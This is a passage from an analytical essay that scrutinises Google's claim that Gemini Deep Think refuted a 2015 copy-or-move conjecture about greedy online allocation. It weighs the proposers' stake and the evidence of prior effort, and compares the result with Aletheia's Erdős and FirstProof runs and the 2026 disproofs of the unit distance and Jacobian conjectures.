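They state outright that Conjecture 15 is false. They explain only that copies interact with Greedy's earlier assignments in a more complex way than the intuition about copying and moving suggested, and they don't propose a weaker inequality to replace the conjecture.

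The section never mentions that its writers had proposed the conjecture. They attribute it to "Korula et al." and refer to "the authors" in the third person, so a reader has to look up the reference to find Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam among them. Researchers often cite their own work this way, so it may just be habit. In Google's announcement, Luong and Mirrokni likewise attribute the conjecture to "a 2015 theory paper" and describe the result as a defeat for "long-standing human intuition", without mentioning that Mirrokni co-wrote the paper.

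Neither text reveals whether the proposers still believed the conjecture in 2026 or had worked on it since 2015. Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni use the word "remarkably" about the model finding the counterexample by itself, not about the conjecture being false.

None of Korula, Mirrokni or Zadimoghaddam seems to have discussed the refutation in an interview, talk or post, and no other specialist in online algorithms seems to have reacted publicly. Specialists may have accepted the counterexample and moved on, or they may never have heard of it. Another contributor to the Gemini paper, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, did talk about his own use of AI. He wrote a complete paper in eight prompts with an AI-integrated editor and said that it felt wrong, as though he had cheated, according to The Decoder.

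### Did experts struggle for a decade?

Luong and Mirrokni write that "experts struggled for a decade to prove this". The Decoder repeats the point, describing the conjecture as one that experts "had failed to resolve for a decade".

The conjecture's reported age is right, since it had been public for ten years and eight months when Google announced the counterexample. The reported struggle to resolve it is much harder to document. Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni cite no earlier attempts in their section, and nobody seems to have published one, though a paper that cites the 2015 work may mention one.

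Buchbinder and colleagues never mention the conjecture in their 2018 paper, though they discuss the open question of whether Greedy reaches 1 − 1/e. The paper is an obvious place to look for an attempt to prove the conjecture. They wanted to simplify and improve the 2015 analysis, and they were in contact with the proposers, whom they thank for sharing the full version of their paper. A proof would have given them 0.567, far more than the 0.5096 they reached by another method.

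The exhaustive search described earlier finds a violation in less than a second on a laptop if ties go to agent 1, which is another reason to doubt that the conjecture received a decade of serious effort. Woodruff and colleagues recommend testing a conjecture by computer on small cases before attempting a general proof, and serious effort over a decade would probably have included such a test. People may have worked only on a proof, or searched with a different rule for ties and simpler valuations, but then they didn't search very hard.

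The claim could still be true. Researchers rarely publish failed proofs, so the lack of published attempts doesn't show that nobody tried. Mirrokni, as one of the proposers, may also know of private attempts, including his own, but the announcement gives no names or details.

The evidence indicates only that the conjecture stayed open for a decade and that few people, if any, worked on it publicly. Woodruff and colleagues write that counterexamples save researchers "from pursuing dead ends", but there is no sign that anyone was still working on this conjecture, which limits the practical benefit of refuting it.

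### "Always less valuable"

Luong and Mirrokni describe the conjecture as a "seemingly obvious rule" that copying an item is "always less valuable" than moving it. Conjecture 15 is weaker and less obvious than that rule.

If their rule is read as a comparison of total welfare, which is one natural reading, it is backwards. Adding a copy leaves Greedy's original assignment in place and cannot reduce its value, whereas moving an item produces another random order. Average welfare is therefore never lower after a copy than after a move. In the published counterexample, Greedy averages 27.03 after a random item is moved to the end and 33.84 after one is copied there.

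The conjecture is only about what the last arrival adds, but "always less" could still mean several things. Each row of the table gives a weaker rule than the row above it, and an instance from earlier in which that rule fails.

| Rule about the last arrival | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| In every order, each item's copy adds less than the moved item | The two-item instance, where a copy of a and the moved a can both add 0.99 |
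| In every order, each item's copy adds no more than the moved item | The instance with p, q and r, where a copy of p can add 1 and the moved p adds 0 |
| On average over all orders, each item's copy adds no more than the moved item | The same instance, where a copy of p adds 1/6 on average and the moved p adds 0 |
| On average over all orders, the copies of all items together add no more than the moved items (the conjecture) | The published counterexample, 20.43 against 20.3 |

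The third row has 1/6 because a copy of p adds 1 when the items arrive in the order p, q, r, and nothing in the other five orders. When p itself arrives last, it never adds anything.

The first three rules fail on instances that satisfy the conjecture. Anyone could have refuted them by hand in 2015, and the proposers never claimed them. The conjecture holds on these instances because it allows a loss on one item to offset a gain on another. In the instance with p, q and r, the copies of r add 11/6 on average, while r adds 2.5 when it arrives last, and this difference more than offsets the one for p.

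In the published counterexample, this cancellation falls just short:

| Item | Average gain from a copy | Average gain when it arrives last |
|---|---|---|
| e | 5.85 | 5.1 |
| x₁ | 5.35 | 5.1 |
| x₂ | 9.23 | 10.1 |

Together, the copies of e and x₁ add 1.00 more than the originals do when the originals come last. The copy of x₂ adds about 0.87 less than its original, so the three copies add about 0.13 more overall, which violates the conjecture.

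The announcement therefore makes the conjecture sound more naive than it was and the refutation sound easier. Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni make the same simplification in their opening summary, describing the gain from copying an item as "bounded by the gain of 'moving' it", but they give the exact inequality a page later. A blog post has to simplify too, but this one could have added "on average", and one of its authors had helped write the original statement.

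### Proposers and promoters

Mirrokni has a considerable stake in how people see Gemini. His Google Research profile, *Vahab S. Mirrokni*, describes him as a Google Fellow and vice president who leads research groups in algorithms and optimization. He joined the company in 2008 and was working there when he helped propose the conjecture. Woodruff and colleagues list him as a corresponding author and mark him as a contributor to the advanced models used in their paper. They do not mark Zadimoghaddam, who also works at Google Research, as a contributor to the models.

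The conjecture's authors are good judges of the mathematics because of their history with the problem. They were also reporting that their own published conjecture was wrong, which people seldom do carelessly. Readers can compare the restated conjecture with the original in the STOC proceedings.

Their position matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check. Readers have only Google's word that the model received no hints and only Mirrokni and his co-author's word that experts had struggled, and both claims make the model look better.

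Knowing the paper's history may also have helped, though the account doesn't mention this. Zadimoghaddam and Mirrokni don't name the researcher who gave the paper to the model, but they are the obvious candidates. Someone who didn't know the paper might well have picked the later version, which doesn't list the conjecture among its open problems. The 2015 version gave the model a false statement with a small counterexample. The researcher need not have chosen it for that reason, and the choice didn't help the model with the mathematics, but it made success more likely.

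The same paper's account of the flawed cryptography preprint has a better safeguard. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who wrote the preprint, co-wrote that account with Woodruff, so they too were reporting their own failure. But the paper lists them at EPFL and Bar-Ilan University, not at Google.

Nobody in a comparable position has confirmed the story of the conjecture. Korula would come closest, as the only one of the three proposers who had no part in the Gemini paper, though Korula also worked at Google Research in 2017. Korula could at least say whether the three spent much time trying to prove the conjecture.

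## What other AI results say about the weight of this one

Google has not disclosed how many papers its researchers tried before the model refuted the copy-or-move conjecture, so this one success gives little idea of how often such a request works. Google did publish both the failures and the successes from a December 2025 run of Aletheia.

### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a huge number of problems, and Thomas Bloom has run a public database of them since 2023. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes giving Aletheia all 700 problems the database then listed as open. The run lasted from December 2 to December 9, and 212 answers passed Aletheia's own checks.

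Mathematicians then went through the 212 answers. Most of the first graders did not specialize in the relevant fields. They worked quickly and cut the pile to 27 candidates, which specialists examined closely. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, and the other 200 came out like this:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question as meant | 50 | 25% |
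| Correct for the question as meant | 13 | 6.5% |

So 63 answers were technically correct, and about two thirds of the gradable answers that Aletheia approved were wrong. The 50 in the middle row often solved a trivial version of the problem. Sometimes Aletheia's answer didn't follow the database's conventions for a technical term, and sometimes the database or Erdős had stated the problem badly.

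Even among the 13 good answers, most were not new. For five of them, Aletheia had found a solution already in print. It worked out three more by itself, but people later found earlier solutions, one of them to a nearly identical problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The other five seemed new, with two settling a whole problem and three settling a part. The count of new solutions was nine before the team finished searching the literature, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an overview from November, puts it at four. The team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

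Feng and colleagues emphasized the failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They complain that people who argue AI is "accelerating science" tend to present only the positive cases and leave out the hours spent checking wrong answers. They name no one, but the same complaint could be made about the Gemini paper, which collects case studies in which the collaboration worked.

The copy-or-move counterexample avoids the three ways in which most of the Erdős answers fell short. The arithmetic is right, two of the conjecture's proposers restated the question, and nobody seems to have published an earlier refutation. By Feng and colleagues' classification, it would probably belong with the complete new solutions, of which Aletheia produced two from 700 problems.

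### FirstProof, and why neither test gives a success rate

Aletheia did far better two months later on the ten FirstProof questions. Two versions of Aletheia answered the same six questions and gave no solution to the other four. In their FirstProof report, Feng and colleagues say that one version got four right and the other five. The headline result of six out of ten counts the better answer to each question.

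That result depends on a majority vote on Problem 8, where five of seven experts accepted the solution. The two dissenters thought it left out too much detail, but they did not point to an error. The experts disagreed mainly about how much revision a proof can need and still count as publishable.

Google's team collected these verdicts itself, and some of the evaluators had ties to Google. The FirstProof organizers did no grading. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they call the first batch an "informal collaborative experiment" without enforced rules. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also credits Aletheia with six proofs, with the same reservation about one, and OpenAI's model with five.

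Nine of the twelve answers from the two versions held up, a much higher share than in December. Feng and colleagues had improved both the agent and its base models since then. But the questions were also more suitable, because the organizers had taken them from their own unpublished work and already had proofs. Many of the Erdős problems were badly stated, and nobody knew whether the rest were within reach.

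Neither test measures what the researchers did with the 2015 paper. Both tested Aletheia, not Deep Think by itself, on questions that people had fixed in advance. Here, the researchers chose the paper, but Deep Think could look through it for whichever open question seemed easiest. This choice should raise the success rate, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

Applying those rates here anyway gives estimates too far apart to be useful. If the request worked on a typical paper as rarely as Aletheia produced something new from the Erdős list, about 5 times in 700, the researchers would have needed about 97 papers for an even chance of at least one success. At a success rate of six in ten, the first paper would probably have been enough.

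### The flaw in a cryptography preprint

The result most similar to the refutation is in the next section of the Gemini paper and concerns a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, "SNARGs for NP from LWE". A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a very short proof that a long computation came out as stated. With one, a phone could check a cloud server's work without redoing it. The preprint claimed to build SNARGs for every problem in NP from a single standard assumption, that a problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. Woodruff and colleagues call such a construction the "holy grail" of the area.

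They gave the preprint to an internal Google model with a five-step protocol:

1. Write a review that only identifies errors and suggests improvements.
2. Criticize that review, verify every derivation in it, and look for invented problems.
3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticize the revision too, and make sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

The model also had to label every gap and every unproven assumption.

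The final review found a mismatch between a definition and a construction. The scheme uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, called a shadow. The definition requires two valid proofs that agree on a certain part to have identical shadows for every choice of the random numbers, but the construction made the shadows identical only with high probability.

The difference matters. Suppose the shadows differ for one choice of random numbers in 2¹⁰⁰. An honest user would never come across that choice, but a cheat could search for it and, if they found it, might be able to pass off a false statement as proved. The security argument assumed the stronger property, so it failed.

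The team consulted two specialists, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who confirmed that the flaw was fatal to the proof and noted that the model had also flagged other, less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev accepted the criticism and added a note to their preprint saying that the proof of the main theorem had a gap.

This finding mattered more than the refutation, since other cryptographers might have built on the preprint. But again, Woodruff and colleagues don't report how many papers the model checked or how often its objections were wrong. Google had used the same approach to give feedback to authors submitting papers to STOC, so the model had presumably reviewed many other papers.

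### May 2026: the unit distance conjecture

Three months after Google's announcement, an OpenAI model refuted a much more famous conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is on the order of n^(4/3).

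*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the conjecture was prominent. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Thomas Bloom points out that most of the effort probably went into proving it, because Erdős consistently believed it was true.

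The disproof generalizes the grid, whose points can be treated as Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b. Two points are one unit apart when their difference, after scaling, has absolute value 1, so the aim is to have many numbers of absolute value 1. OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly large number systems while keeping the same small set of primes. The supply of numbers of absolute value 1 then grows fast enough for the number of pairs one unit apart to exceed n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

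In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, one explicit choice gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Nobody could check the result by counting distances. Any fixed ε is enough to refute the conjecture, but other researchers soon began looking for larger values, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

According to Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the remarks, the model had no human help once it had the problem. It produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the argument, and he was soon convinced. The nine mathematicians then wrote a shorter proof. Will Sawin noticed, for instance, that a single prime was enough where the model had used several.

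### July 2026: the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old when Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Stephen Smale put the conjecture on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how the map stretches or squashes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

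The counterexample sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The first point is easy to check because x and y are zero. The other two take a few lines of fractions, and the determinant takes a page of algebra or a computer algebra program.

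Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, on July 20, the day they give for the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that for a map of this degree, well over a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, while the map itself has far fewer coefficients to adjust. He thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

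A geometric explanation followed within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors comes from three different pairs, depending on which factor is the linear one, so three inputs give the same output. A small change to a pair cannot swap its factors, so nearby inputs still have different outputs. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits this explanation to Speyer and an infinite family of further counterexamples to Gallagher.

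The human contribution is less clear than in the OpenAI case. Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Bartosz Naskręcki cautions that the result took more than a one-line prompt. Anthropic discloses in a footnote to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that the prompt included encouragement, similar to the "keep going" messages in a later project.

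That later project shows how much failed work a single success can involve. An Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. After the employee told it to try again, about 60 copies worked for a day and a half. They improved a related bound but did not prove the hypothesis. If Anthropic had published only the bound and the opening request, readers would not have known about the failed ideas, the second request or the number of copies involved.

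### Where the February result fits

| | Copy-or-move | Unit distance | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed | 2015 | 1946 | 1939 |
| Earlier attention | No published attempts found | Decades of work, $500 prize | Smale's list of 18 problems |
| Human part | Chose the paper and made a general request | Posed the problem | Posed the problem and encouraged the model |
| Disproof | A table with 14 nonzero values | An infinite family of point sets, with a proof | One map and three points |
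| Checked by | Two of the proposers | Outside specialists | Outside mathematicians and two proof assistants |
| Still open | Greedy's exact ratio | The exact growth rate | The two-dimensional case |

The copy-or-move refutation is the easiest of the three to check and has the narrowest consequences. The Jacobian counterexample immediately affected other conjectures. For instance, *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) turns it into explicit counterexamples to a conjecture about quite different polynomials. But according to the November overview, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which the counterexample doesn't settle.

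One can read the February result as an early sign of the other two. In all three cases a model refuted a plausible statement by constructing a counterexample. Arul Shankar read the OpenAI model's chain of thought and found that it mostly looked for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Deep Think likewise refuted the copy-or-move conjecture although nobody had suggested it was false. Litt suspects that some well-known problems stay open because the people working on them are attached to a wrong belief about the answer. A model that tries to prove the unpopular answer has an advantage on such problems, whatever their size.

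The other reading is that Deep Think solved a small finite search problem that few people had looked at. Gowers's proposed measure of a proof's difficulty helps make this precise. It is the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, with an allowance for the time the expert then needs. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, though a valuable one when everybody believes the conjecture. For copy-or-move, that hint is nearly enough, because the quick laptop search described earlier would then find one.

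An expert would need more hints for the unit distance problem. They would also have to think of replacing the Gaussian integers, and then of using number systems of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Even then, serious work would probably remain. Gowers still guesses that the full list of hints is fairly short, and he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it.

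Skeptics have also played down the later results. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, thinks the Jacobian counterexample mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", according to Smithsonian Magazine. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the specialists who worked through the unit distance disproof could have found a counterexample themselves with similar effort, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. Feng and colleagues similarly think their Erdős problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

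The two readings are compatible, but the second explains the February result without relying on later events. Deep Think did all of the work alone, but the task was small. A counterexample with three items and two agents was very thin evidence for predicting that the Jacobian conjecture would be disproved, even though that prediction would have been right. The February result also wasn't the first refutation of its kind. In December, Aletheia had found a simple counterexample to one of the Erdős problems, the one that turned out to resemble the olympiad question.

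A stronger sign came from FirstProof in the same month. Its Problem 7 was listed as open in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, and the first solution was still unpublished when Aletheia attempted it. One version of Aletheia gave a fatally flawed argument. The other used roughly ten times as much computing power as on any earlier problem, and all three experts who checked its solution judged it correct.
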